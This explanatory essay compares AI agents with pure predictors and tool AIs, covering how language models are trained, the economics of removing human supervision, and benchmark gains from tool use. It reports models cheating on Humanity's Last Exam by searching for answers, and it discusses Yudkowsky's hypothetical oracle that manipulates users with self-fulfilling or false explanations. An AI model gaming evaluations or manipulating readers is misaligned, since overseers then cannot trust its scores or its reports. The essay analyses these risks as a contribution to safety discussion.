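# Why developers build AI agents rather than pure predictors, and how agents are trained

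## What separates a predictor, a tool and an agent?

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal over several steps, using what it observes along the way. A coding agent, for instance, reads a bug report, edits the program, runs the tests, checks which ones fail and edits again. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network that developers first train to predict text. Developers can use such a model only for forecasts and advice, leaving people to act, or they can train it further and connect it to software so that it acts by itself.

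Developers increasingly build agents, and Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use the example of a driverless taxi to explain why. A taxi would be of little use if the passenger had to specify every turn, whereas an agent needs only a destination and some constraints and works out the rest. This delegation also means that humans no longer make those decisions, which is why some researchers would rather have AI that only predicts or advises.

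### Four terms

A *pure predictor* is a system that developers train only to estimate what is true or what comes next, and whose outputs are not selected for their effects on the world. Examples include programs that recognise handwritten digits and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Chai and Railton observe that people do not typically call these systems agents, because they only predict and categorise. A pure predictor can still predict what agents will do. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence what happens. Suppose a system forecasts that a bank will fail, and the forecast starts a run on the bank. The system can still be a pure predictor, even if it foresaw the run, as long as the run did not influence which forecast it gave.

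A *tool AI* computes and displays options and leaves every decision and action to a person. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed the idea in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He criticised the institute, a nonprofit that hoped to make a superhuman agent safe by giving it the right goals, for overlooking this simpler option. His example was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one. A user who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. Google Maps gains nothing by tricking anybody, because it isn't designed to raise or lower any quantity in the world.

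Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two-step procedures that differ only in the second step. Both first calculate which action would score highest on some parameter, given a fixed body of data. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user: the action, its likely intermediate effects, and other actions that scored well. The agent executes the action. If the code calculates and executes in separate steps, a programmer can replace the instruction to execute with an instruction to display. Karnofsky thought this was true of practically all software then in existence.

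Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the institute under criticism, disagreed on both counts in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He pointed out that most software acts without presenting options to a user. A computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix and a trading program places its orders this way. He also thought that displaying a plan involves hidden choices, because a program that has found a complicated plan needs a criterion for choosing how to explain it. If the program scores explanations by how accurate the user's beliefs are afterwards, it may choose a self-fulfilling report. For example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the program answers that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and dies, which makes the report accurate at no cost. If the program instead scores explanations by how well things turn out, it may choose a useful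 falsehood.

This objection applies when a program chooses explanations by predicting how they will affect the reader. Google Maps doesn't do this. It draws a route on a map, which anyone can check by looking at it. But nobody can tell by looking at a DNA sequence that it makes a protein that cures cancer, another of Yudkowsky's examples. The harder an answer is to verify, the more a tool's value depends on its explanation. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) reported that he had once thought the tool-agent distinction was a likely reason AI experts seemed unworried, but had changed his view. This change was about the experts and didn't affect the distinction itself.

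*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an *oracle* as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. This definition describes how the AI communicates, not how it works internally. Karnofsky complained that writers on oracles usually imagined an agent with its own goals that could pursue them only through a text screen. He used *tool* to mean an AI without goals of its own.

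The terms therefore overlap. A chatbot that developers have tuned to give answers people rate highly is an oracle, because it only answers questions. Its users decide what to do with the answers, so they are using it as a tool. But it is not a pure predictor, because the tuning selected its answers for their effect on the people who rated them.

### Agentic planning

*Agent* is the loosest of the four words, and much of the argument about AI risk depends on a narrower notion. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls it agentic planning. A system does agentic planning if it "makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives", based on a model of the world. His main example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The person has a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and uses it to choose actions whose outcomes rate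 highly by some criterion.

Philosophers can dispute whether even humans literally work this way. Carlsmith avoids the dispute by requiring only that a system come close enough for an observer to predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. A particular algorithm is one of many things he does not require.

A system can count as an agent without having an explicit objective function, and even if it is not helpful to describe it as maximising expected utility. Its objectives can be complicated, short-term and different from one situation to the next. It may plan only some of the time, and have an objective only when someone gives it a task. It need not modify itself or keep learning after training. Its plans can be solely about how to use its own computation. Its parts may do no agentic planning themselves, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it plans at all. It also needs no particular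 range of actions, so a system that can only answer questions may qualify.

That definition is broad, and Carlsmith acknowledges that its boundaries are unclear. He says that being unclear about concepts like this is one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

### From text prediction to reinforcement learning

Whether a language model plans in this sense depends partly on how its developers trained it. They usually do so in stages.

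The first stage, pretraining, teaches a network to predict the next token. Developers start with a network whose weights, its adjustable numbers, are random, and with a very large body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did follow, and it repeats this an enormous number of times. To produce text, a program draws a token from the network's probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Neither process scores the text's effect on a reader. But the training text is full of people pursuing their aims, and Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that a network trained to imitate it picks up human drives as well as grammar.

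Supervised fine-tuning uses the same training procedure as pretraining, but on different data. Developers collect a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, typically instructions paired with good responses, and train the network to predict the responses. A freshly pretrained model may continue a question with five more questions, because its corpus contains lists of questions. After fine-tuning, it answers the question. The examples can also be step-by-step records of someone carrying out a task. In both cases the model learns to reproduce existing text rather than learning from its own attempts.

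Reinforcement learning scores a network's attempts instead of giving it a model answer to copy. The scores can come from a person, a second network that imitates people's ratings, or a program that checks whether the code runs. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. This lets developers train behaviour that they could not have demonstrated, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. It also means that training selects outputs for what they achieve. When the scores come from human ratings, Bengio and colleagues note, training rewards outputs for their effects on the people judging them, which the definition of a pure predictor rules out.

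Researchers in reinforcement learning habitually call the trained network an agent. The AI researcher Alex Turner thinks this habit has done harm, and in *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* (2023) he recommends the neutral word *policy*, meaning the rule that maps a system's observations to probabilities over its next action. A policy might search internally for ways to reach a represented goal, or it might be a collection of reflexes, and knowing that it was trained by reinforcement learning isn't enough to tell which. Turner compares calling it an agent before finding out to a detective "randomly calling one of the suspects 'criminal.'" The field was already using the term this way by 1995, long before anyone could have studied what large networks learn.

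Turner leans towards the view that reinforcement learning leads a model to combine its abilities from pretraining in pursuit of goals. He considers several pieces of evidence for this, including that a policy's current behaviour shapes the data it learns from next and that animal brains seem to do something similar, but finds most of them weak. He warns that a model that has only been pretrained could also seek power.

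A reviewer of the post on the forum LessWrong replied that Turner has a point but takes it too far. If an agent is something that learns a model of its environment, makes plans with it and executes them, then the whole learning process fits best, with the policy as the plan it produces. A finished policy on its own may fail in environments unlike those it was trained in, so whether it counts as an agent depends on whether it can keep learning within a single task. This seems the right question. A coding agent that reads an unfamiliar error message and changes its approach is visibly doing at least a little of this learning.

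### Hard cases

A thermostat reads a temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the boiler on or off. People say that it is "trying" to keep the house warm, but nobody is tempted to say that it plans to, which is partly why Carlsmith stresses planning. He excludes the thermostat because it does nothing close to planning with a model of the world. Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree, with a profile of seven capacities: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all of this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of this. A robot vacuum that learns the layout of a room and starts itself when dust builds up has these capacities to a low degree, and they see little reason not to call it an agent. Which household appliances count as agents matters little for the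 choice that developers face.

Carlsmith counts AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, as an agentic planner. It looks ahead through possible moves, evaluates the resulting positions and plays the move that comes out best. But it plans only board moves, so its skill at planning is no cause for alarm. Carlsmith says AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo, lacks strategic awareness, his term for a model of the world good enough to represent the effects of gaining power over people.

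If the operator instead shows AlphaZero's preferred moves to a grandmaster, who decides what to play, the search inside the system is unchanged. Karnofsky, who mentions the chess engine Rybka, would call this tool mode. His test depends on what happens to the output, while the notion of agentic planning also concerns how the system produced it. The remaining cases are hard because these two criteria can give different answers.

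A language model given the words "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan:" may continue them with a plan. Carlsmith says that this does not qualify it as an agent, because it is writing what plausibly comes next rather than selecting outputs that promote its own objectives. He had in mind GPT-3, a 2020 model trained purely to predict text, and he adds that a model of that type might plan internally as it writes, which its output alone would not reveal. Today's assistants have usually been through reinforcement learning as well, so his conclusion is less certain for them, though the plans they write may look the same.

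Developers can build an agent from the same model by adding a loop and a terminal. A short program sends the model a description of the task, runs the command the model writes, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the model signals that the task is finished. On each call the model still continues a text, but the computer now executes its prediction of what a competent engineer would type next. The combined system is an agent, even if the model alone was not, because it chooses and carries out actions over several steps in light of what it observes. Karnofsky argued that a programmer can easily replace "execute" with "display", but the reverse change is just as easy.

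The last case is a system that only answers questions but plans how to find the answers. It chooses which sources to consult, reads them, and searches again if something is missing. Carlsmith allows that even forecasting may benefit from such planning, and his definition covers this system. Karnofsky's tool takes its data as fixed, or has at most a safe, pre-set list of simple ways to collect more, such as querying a search engine. If it needs anything else, it tells the user what and why. People could relax this limit step by step as they gained experience. A research assistant that decides its own searches is thus a small agent whose product a person uses as a tool. The objective its planning serves matters more. Planning which document to open next doesn't interfere with the reader's judgement, but if the system planned what the reader would do after reading, it would be the manipulative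 oracle that worried Yudkowsky.

### Agency in the weights and agency in the scaffold

The agency of the model with a terminal could come from the network's weights or from the ordinary code around it, which engineers call a *scaffold* or harness. Carlsmith's example of an automated chief executive shows how much the code can supply. One component predicts what a plan would do to the company's long-term earnings. Another generates plans that the first predicts will do well. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the chosen plan into tasks. None of the components has to be trying to raise earnings, but the whole system plans to raise them because its designers arranged the parts to do so.

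How much the code prescribes often shows where a system's agency comes from. At one extreme, the scaffold is a script that fixes every step, and the model fills in blanks. The undated essay *45 Thoughts About Agents* denies that such a system is an agent. It defines an agent as a system that keeps pursuing its goal when something unexpected happens, whereas a script for booking a flight breaks when the airline changes its booking procedure. At the other extreme, the scaffold is the bare loop described above. It doesn't specify how to divide the task or what to do after a failure, so any persistence and recovery the system shows must come from the model's weights.

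It matters whether a system's goal is in the scaffold's code or the network's weights, because people can read code. An engineer can see what goal the scaffold's code gives the model, limit the number of steps or delete the loop. Nobody can read a goal from a network's weights in that way, and Bengio and colleagues worry mostly about implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and may be unable to detect. Their proposal, the Scientist AI, keeps the network a predictor and puts whatever agency a task needs into code that people can audit. They acknowledge that their safety guarantees for the predictor would not stop somebody from building it into an agent.

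Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect developers to end up with agentic planners: such systems are useful, the available techniques may favour them, and they may arise unintentionally as systems become more sophisticated. He puts the most weight on usefulness. Gwern Branwen also starts with usefulness when he argues, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that tools will lose out to agents.

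## Why would an agent earn more than a predictor that advises a person?

A company that wants its customers to pay their overdue invoices could buy a system that predicts who will pay late and drafts reminders for an employee to read, correct and send. Or it could buy one that sends the reminders itself, reads the replies and agrees on payment dates. With the first system, the company also pays for the employee's time.

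The economic argument for agents generalises from cases like this. People buy software to get results, and advice produces a result only after someone reads it, judges it and carries it out. As software gets faster and cheaper, that person accounts for a larger share of the time and cost. A company that does without the person can then charge less or work faster than one that doesn't. Each step of this argument holds in some markets but not in others.

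### Results and advice

Branwen writes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that autonomous agents are "what we and the free market want". People want an image classifier so they can find a particular photo, not for its low error rate. An investor would rather have the money than excellent advice about which stock to hold for a few microseconds. A Google Maps user wants to reach the destination without driving.

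In the Google Maps case, a person spends time both approving the advice and carrying it out. Approving a route takes seconds, while driving it may take half an hour, so the driver would pay much more to avoid the driving. A developer can automate the execution and still leave the approval to a person, as when a program prepares a payment and waits for someone to press a button. Such a program is more than a tool in Karnofsky's sense because it acts, but a person still makes each decision. It is harder to say whether developers will keep that approval step.

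An agent can also earn more than a predictor when people still make every decision. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting which one a viewer would watch next. It then switched to reinforcement learning, which takes into account what a recommendation leads to later. Branwen cites a 2019 talk in which the lead researcher called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, because it could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of offering familiar content. Viewers still pick every video, but the recommender earned more because it chose recommendations for their effects, which a pure predictor does not do.

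In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) expects competition to do the same to advice in general. If developers compete on demand for their systems' answers, the most appealing advice will win, and it will often be harmful. So even a market that kept people in charge of every action wouldn't necessarily supply the honest tools Karnofsky had in mind.

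Karnofsky thought in 2012 that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly the full range of human abilities. He argued that replacing "execute" with "display" would be easy, and that a general tool would be extraordinarily useful and much safer than an agent. These are good reasons to think that developers could build tools, and perhaps that they should, but weak reasons to expect tools to win in the market. This is because the buyer pays the whole cost of the employee who reads the advice, but gets only a small share of the benefit if the world avoids a dangerous kind of AI.

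Drexler raises a better objection in his chapter on design. Clients who commission a complicated system often don't know what they want until they have seen some options and what each would cost. Helping them find out is part of the designer's job, so he calls human oversight "not an impediment, but a source of value". A kitchen that a machine chose and installed without asking the client would be a bad product, even if it arrived quickly. This seems right, and it means that buyers want results without advice only when they can say beforehand what a good result would be. But once clients have approved the kitchen design, they gain little from approving each order for screws.

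### The person as the slowest step

Engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a whole process becomes when they speed up one part of it. Let p be that part's share of the original time, and s the factor by which it becomes faster. The speed-up of the whole process is

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

The denominator is the new duration as a fraction of the old one. The untouched part still takes 1 − p, and the improved part takes p/s. However large s becomes, S never exceeds 1/(1 − p).

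Branwen's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a person overseeing the algorithm accounts for half of the delay in each decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm would only double the firm's speed, while a rival without an overseer would not have this limit.

The gain from removing the person also grows as the machine gets faster. If the person and the machine each take one second per decision, removing the person doubles the speed. If the machine becomes ten times faster while the person's pace stays the same, a decision takes 1.1 seconds with the person and 0.1 seconds without, so removing the person makes the process 11 times faster. If the machine becomes a hundred times faster than it was at the start, removing the person makes the process 101 times faster.

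Amdahl's law can count against agents too. If approval takes up only 10% of a process, removing it multiplies output by 1/0.9, a gain of 11%. A lot of business is probably like this, because most of the waiting happens elsewhere. In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, the economist Kevin Bryan (2025) gives the example of a carmaker that uses an agent to find a parts supplier. The agent could search and negotiate much faster than people can, but it would need information from employees, some of whom have reasons to hide how much work the new part would save. Somebody might then have to sign a 20,000-page contract that no human could understand. Removing the purchasing manager's approval would not solve these problems.

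Bryan still expects agents to affect a much wider range of economic activity than chatbots, because agents need human intervention less often. But he thinks the benefits will lag behind what the technology can do, perhaps by many years.

Amdahl's law, as used here, also concerns how long one piece of work takes, not how much work gets done. An insurer whose staff can't approve claims fast enough can hire more people and settle more claims, even though each claim takes as long as before. Branwen reports that the US Air Force found it extremely difficult to recruit and keep enough people to oversee its drones, but for most firms the extra staff are a cost to weigh against their benefits. In high-frequency trading, extra staff wouldn't help, because the trade would be lost in the time a person takes to approve it.

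Drexler offers a different solution to delay, which is to keep people involved without holding up the work. He separates three roles. People *participate* when they act within the process, which can slow it down. They needn't slow it down when they give *guidance* by setting its objectives and assessing its results, or when they *monitor* it by watching things like resource use and stepping in if something looks wrong.

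He makes this case only for basic AI research, meaning work on things like algorithms and training methods, and says that real-world applications raise different concerns. He argues that basic research need not affect the world directly. This holds only if the systems under development cannot reach anything outside the laboratory.

The distinction is also useful for applications, but it doesn't justify tool AI. A system that people guide and monitor still acts on its own between interventions, so it is a supervised agent. Monitoring also protects people only if they can react before the damage is done. This is why Branwen was unsurprised by the debacle at the trading firm Knight Capital. A firm in that business can't keep many people in its decision loops, and the few it has may struggle to find a fault before the losses mount.

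### When does removing supervision pay?

Where a delay isn't fatal, a buyer can compare what supervision costs with what it prevents. Call the value of a successful task V and the loss from a failed one L. Supervision costs h per task, including wages and the cost of waiting. The task succeeds with probability p_h if a human supervises it and p_a if the agent works alone. The expected profit per task is then

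with supervision: p_h V − (1 − p_h) L − h

without supervision: p_a V − (1 − p_a) L

The buyer should remove the supervisor when the second amount is larger, which happens when

h > (p_h − p_a)(V + L)

The right-hand side is what the supervisor is worth. It contains V + L because turning a failure into a success gains the buyer V and saves the buyer L.

Suppose supervision costs $20 per task, a success is worth $100 and a failure costs $300. V + L is then $400, and 20/400 is 0.05, so removing the supervisor raises profit if it lowers the success rate by less than 5 percentage points. If the success rate is 97% with a supervisor and 93% without, the buyer makes $68 per task with supervision and $72 without it, even though the unsupervised agent fails more than twice as often. If the agent alone succeeded only 90% of the time, the buyer would make $60 per task without supervision and would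 do better to keep the supervisor.

The threshold depends heavily on L, the cost of a failure. If L were $30,000 instead of $300, an autonomous agent would earn more only if it caused fewer than about one extra failure in 1,500 tasks. Companies will therefore probably remove supervision first where mistakes cost little or are easy to undo.

An agent can do some parts of a job by itself and ask for approval on others. For example, it can reorder printer paper without asking but check with a person before it signs a lease. Drexler expects something like this, with systems that predict which actions would worry people and ask for advice about those. Selective approval takes less of people's time than approving everything, and it may preserve most of the benefit. How well it works depends on how well the system judges when to ask.

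Supervision also becomes less worthwhile as the agent improves. Suppose a supervisor catches and repairs a fixed share c of the agent's failures and never spoils a success. Then p_h − p_a equals c(1 − p_a). If c is 80% and the dollar amounts are the original ones, autonomy earns more than supervision once the agent fails on fewer than 6.25% of tasks. Checking good work takes about as long as checking bad work, so supervision costs more per mistake caught as mistakes become rarer. This effect weakens if companies use better agents for more consequential work, since L then rises.

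The share of mistakes that people catch may also fall. Branwen argues that people who leave most decisions to a machine lose the skill to check it, like drivers who follow GPS directions, and may eventually do more harm than good. He cites advanced chess, in which humans play with the help of computers. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later players let the program do most of the playing and picked among its suggestions. From around 2007, he writes, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. Once a supervisor lowers the success rate, p_h − p_a is negative, and the buyer should remove the supervisor even if supervision is free.

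Chess is an unusually favourable case for this argument because its rules never change and nobody disputes who won. Branwen also mentions airliners, where human error now causes most accidents, and he is unsure whether pilots make flying safer on balance. Accident statistics can't settle this because they include the crashes that pilots caused but not the ones they prevented.

The formula leaves out two things that favour supervision. First, failures can happen together. A thousand copies of the same agent can make the same mistake on the same day, and a company that could absorb any one of these losses might not survive them all. Second, the buyer needs to know p_a to use the formula, but nobody knows it for a new system. Supervising the system for a few months is one way to find out.

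### How much planning does the work need?

An agent earns more than a predictor that advises a person only if it can do the job without the person, and Carlsmith thinks many jobs require planning. Planning is useful for a very wide range of tasks, particularly in complicated, new situations with little room for trial and error. Examples include selling a product profitably, running an experiment and winning an election. The smaller tasks within them, such as gathering information and allocating money, often require planning too. A society that refused to build AI systems that plan could avoid some risks, but it would also give up much of what AI could do for it.

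This claim is about planning, whereas Branwen's economic argument is mainly about acting. A system can plan and then show its plan to a person. Carlsmith agrees that people could do some of the sub-tasks in an automated process, including oversight, and that this could be a useful check. He also finds it plausible that people will increasingly slow the process down as the machines get faster, and that this will create pressure to automate the remaining sub-tasks. He needs something like the Amdahl argument to conclude that systems will plan without people, and not just that planning is useful.

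He gives the most weight to planning's usefulness. He says he would be substantially reassured if planning weren't uniquely useful for some of the tasks people want done. His worry that planning might arise unintentionally also depends partly on its usefulness, since training is more likely to produce a kind of thinking that helps with the task.

But he notes that translating a text or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require planning, at least at the levels of performance he had seen, and perhaps most valuable tasks won't either. Specialised systems, like workers in a factory, may need less planning than general ones. Companies may also avoid systems that plan because they are risky. He observed in 2021 that existing AI systems mostly didn't plan with a broad understanding of the world, which might be a clue about which systems would matter economically.

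That last consideration looks weaker now, because AI companies have since put a great deal of effort into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page from the If Anyone Builds It campaign against superhuman AI, attributes this effort to what users want and what excites investors. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. A company's plans show what it expects to sell, which is weaker evidence than sales.

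Carlsmith cautions against assuming that machines will need a certain ability for a task because humans use it. He thinks such arguments have a poor track record. When he wrote, programs could write complex code and play the strategy game StarCraft, which might seem to require high-level planning, but it was unclear whether they were planning at all. Self-driving cars managed with little understanding of the wider situation. Squirrels bury nuts for the winter, though it isn't obvious that they have a plan. The economic argument can still hold, because a buyer who wants an invoice paid doesn't care whether the system planned. But if machines can do these tasks without planning, competition could produce machines that act on their own without producing the planners that Carlsmith worries about.

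Drexler goes further in a chapter titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value". He argues that buyers want particular services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service requires every ability. Competition should therefore favour systems that concentrate on a bounded task, because effort spent on anything else is wasted.

The agents he has in mind are general systems that rewrite themselves and pursue open-ended goals. He allows for "stable agent services", which would include a self-driving car. So he is objecting to the idea that buyers need one all-purpose agent, rather than to the claim that they prefer action to advice. He has a point, since a firm that wants its invoices paid doesn't need a system that can also redesign itself.

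Some goals are hard to divide up in advance, though. Bryan uses an example from the economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, in which someone gives an AI $100,000 and tells it to set up a web store and earn $1,000,000. The sum is limited, but the work could involve almost anything a business does. Drexler would have a collection of services do the work, and whether they could do it as well as a single agent is a question about architecture. Carlsmith suggests that, instead of building each specialised service separately, it may be most efficient to train a general planner first and then adapt it to specific tasks, especially where there is little training data.

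### One buyer's gain and everybody's race

So far the question has been whether one buyer would profit from removing a supervisor. Branwen makes the stronger claim that markets and wars penalise anyone who holds back from using agents, because some people will choose agents and the others will then have to compete with them. Whether this pressure exists depends on the kind of advantage the agent gives.

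Two trading firms compete for opportunities worth $100 each (the numbers are again invented). If both employ an overseer, they are equally fast, and each makes $50 per opportunity on average. If only one firm dismisses its overseer, it wins every trade but loses an expected $20 per opportunity by running unsupervised, so it makes $80 and its rival makes nothing. If both dismiss their overseers, they are equally fast again and make $30 each. Each firm is better off without an overseer whatever the other does, so both end up with $30 instead of $50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both firms would welcome a rule that made them keep their overseers.

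In bookkeeping, by contrast, a firm that saves $4 per task by letting an agent work alone saves it whether or not its rivals do the same. A rival that keeps people involved has somewhat higher costs, but it may be able to charge more if its customers value the extra care. It is under pressure, but it won't lose all its business to a competitor that is a millisecond faster. In Branwen's trading example, speed is valuable only relative to competitors' speed, and it would be a mistake to assume that most of the economy works that way.

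A choice that profits the buyer can harm other people. In the earlier example, removing supervision raised the failure rate by 4 percentage points and made the buyer $4 per task. If each failure also cost some outsider $200, the extra failures would cost outsiders $8 per task, twice what the buyer gained. A law that made the buyer pay for this damage would raise L to $500. The buyer could then accept an increase of only 3.3 points in the failure rate, less than the 4 points that removing supervision would add, and so would keep the supervisor. Branwen acknowledges that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the adoption of agents, or stop it in places, but he insists that "the pressure will always be there", which can be true even if agents are often not adopted.

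Drexler accepts that competition will lead people to hand fast, tactical decisions to machines, such as those in financial trading and missile defence, but he denies that the same will happen to strategy. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and strategy usually allows people time to consider them. Even a strategy that requires an instant response can be planned slowly, as American nuclear strategy has been for decades. In an emergency, a leader could scan a menu of good options and quickly choose one by gut feeling. Drexler expects senior people to keep their authority, since giving it up would bring them growing risks and shrinking benefits.

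This argument is more persuasive about who will hold the authority than about how much that will matter. Carlsmith notes that if a person's role doesn't meaningfully constrain what the system does, it may make no difference whether a human or a machine fills it. That is nearly the case for a leader who picks within seconds from a machine-written list and has no independent way to judge the entries, but it is far from the case for a company leader who has a month to decide and advisers who disagree with each other.

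Branwen concludes that buyers will systematically prefer agents to tools "unless they’re considerably worse". He doesn't think they will be, because he expects the ability to act to make a system better at prediction too.

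## Does the ability to act also make a system better at thinking and predicting?

A programmer wants to know which of 1,000 successive versions of a program introduced a bug. She only wants information, but she will probably get it sooner if she can use each test result to choose which version to test next than if she can only study existing results.

Branwen generalizes from cases like this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He expects agents to be better than tool AIs at inference and learning, as well as at acting, because a system that has learned to choose actions can also choose its data, tools and experiments, and how long to compute. If he is right, even a buyer who wants only good predictions, and doesn't mind paying an employee to act on them, should prefer an agent.

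### The superset proof

Branwen offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can decline to do anything except communicate its answer, and it then behaves exactly like a tool. So it can match the tool where actions don't help and beat it where they do. In symbols, let T be the set of strategies open to the tool and A the set open to the agent. Every strategy in T is also in A, so

best score in A ≥ best score in T

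He attaches two conditions: the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and a horizon long enough for exploration to be worthwhile. For example, an agent might spend ten minutes learning its way around a database and then save one minute on every later question. It would save 90 minutes overall if a hundred questions remained, but lose five minutes if only five remained. He also concedes that someone could accept the proof and still believe that agents and tools are equally intelligent, since the inequality allows a tie.

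These conditions matter more than the proof. The inequality compares the best possible strategies, but a trained system uses whichever strategy its training found. An agent that searches the web for something it already knew, and then relies on a page that is wrong, does worse than a tool that couldn't search. The proof can't show how often this happens.

Branwen acknowledges that agents are harder to build and that training them can take much more computation. He says some parts of the system will learn from fewer examples, but the extra flexibility also requires data. He still expects the agents' advantage to grow as hardware improves and tasks get harder.

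### Choosing what to learn from

The programmer with the bug can start by testing version 500. If it has the bug, the first faulty version is between 1 and 500. If it doesn't, the first faulty version is between 501 and 1,000. Each further test can halve the remaining candidates in the same way, so ten tests are enough, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. If she tested the versions one by one from the oldest, she would need about 500 tests on average and 999 at worst.

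Machine learning researchers call it active learning when a system chooses which examples get labelled. Branwen cites a toy problem that Burr Settles discussed in 2010, in which the number of labels needed to reduce the error to ε is proportional to 1/ε with random examples, but to log(1/ε) with well-chosen ones. An error of one in a thousand would take roughly a thousand labels with random examples and roughly ten with well-chosen ones.

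The saving is this large only because each answer gives information about many other candidates. If one of 1,000 identical-looking keys opens a door, each failed attempt rules out only one key, and choosing which to try first doesn't help. Most real problems are somewhere in between. A drug trial that can stop early, or shift patients towards the treatments that are hardest to assess, saves a useful fraction of its cost, but not 99%.

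A tool could also get much of this benefit. It could display "test version 500 next", wait for a person to run the test, and then display the next suggestion. It would still need only ten tests and would end up with the same knowledge as the agent. Waiting for the person would make it slower, though, so the economic argument for agents still applies.

In Branwen's stronger examples, the useful data doesn't exist until the system acts. A large collection of random robot-arm movements may not contain a single successful grip, so a system that studies it can't learn to grip. An agent can try its best guess, see how it fails and try something slightly better. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in a database of human Go games. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, partly because it explored positions that never appeared in the database. Programs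 trained only on human games can also be helpless against moves so bad that no human in the database played them.

Go is a favourable case, though, because a computer can simulate millions of games quickly and determine with certainty who won each one. A system exploring the effects of a new drug has to wait for results from patients.

Branwen also uses "action" very broadly. His examples include attention, the mechanism by which a network gives some parts of its input more weight than others, and programs that adjust the size of each training step. These improve performance, but GPT-3 used attention throughout and was about as close to a pure predictor as any large language model has been. A system can choose which parts of a passage to weight more heavily without anyone selecting its outputs for their effects on the world. So his examples show that choice is useful in computation, but not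 that the best predictor will be an agent in the sense that worries people.

### Do tools help when the answer is only information?

Developers now often report two scores for a model on the same questions, one with tools such as web search and code execution and one without. Comparing the scores is a fairly direct test of whether acting helps a system answer questions. They often use Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions across many subjects.

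In 2025, tools helped only a little. *TUMIX* (2025) compared agents with different tools on this exam. In the first round, before any agent refined its answers, an agent that reasoned only in text got 20.8% right, one with search got 21.7%, and one with code got 21.2%. Agents with both search and code got between 20.8% and 23.0%, depending on the design.

The gains in 2026 are much larger. Most of the figures below come from the Chinese developer DeepSeek's model card for V4 Pro 0813, which Interfaze's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* reproduces with competitors' scores. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's own tests.

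| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (preview) | 37.7 | 48.2 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 40.5 | 54.7 | 14.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 43.5 | 56.0 | 12.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.3 | 63.0 | 9.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |

DeepSeek's newer model scores 7 points below Claude Opus 4.8 without tools and 2 points above it with tools, so a buyer who wanted only answers would choose differently depending on whether the models were allowed to act.

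Small differences between these scores aren't very meaningful, because developers reported the scores themselves and didn't all use the same tools or limits. With tools, Mythos Preview could also use up to 3 million tokens, so some of its gain may come from thinking for longer.

A model with web access can also cheat by searching for the exam's answers. Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss the exam, had another model review the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it by cheating. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lowered that model's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detection method found three more instances of cheating. This correction is much smaller than the gains in the table, but it covers only the cheating that Anthropic could detect.

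Even honest searching may only show that a model can look things up, which is different from thinking better. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam as a benchmark where retrieval plays a minor role, because the questions often require expert reasoning that documents don't supply. That description fits the small differences in *TUMIX* better than the large ones in the table. Perhaps the newer models benefit more from running code, or are better at deciding what to search for.

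*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models with and without tools on 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence such as spectra and microscope images. When tools were available, each model could decide whether to use them. All eleven scored higher with tools. Qwen3.8 Flash rose from 36.6% to 45.5%, while Gemini 4 Argon, the best model, which could search but not run code, rose only from 54.9% to 56.1%. Differences between the interfaces may account for part of this.

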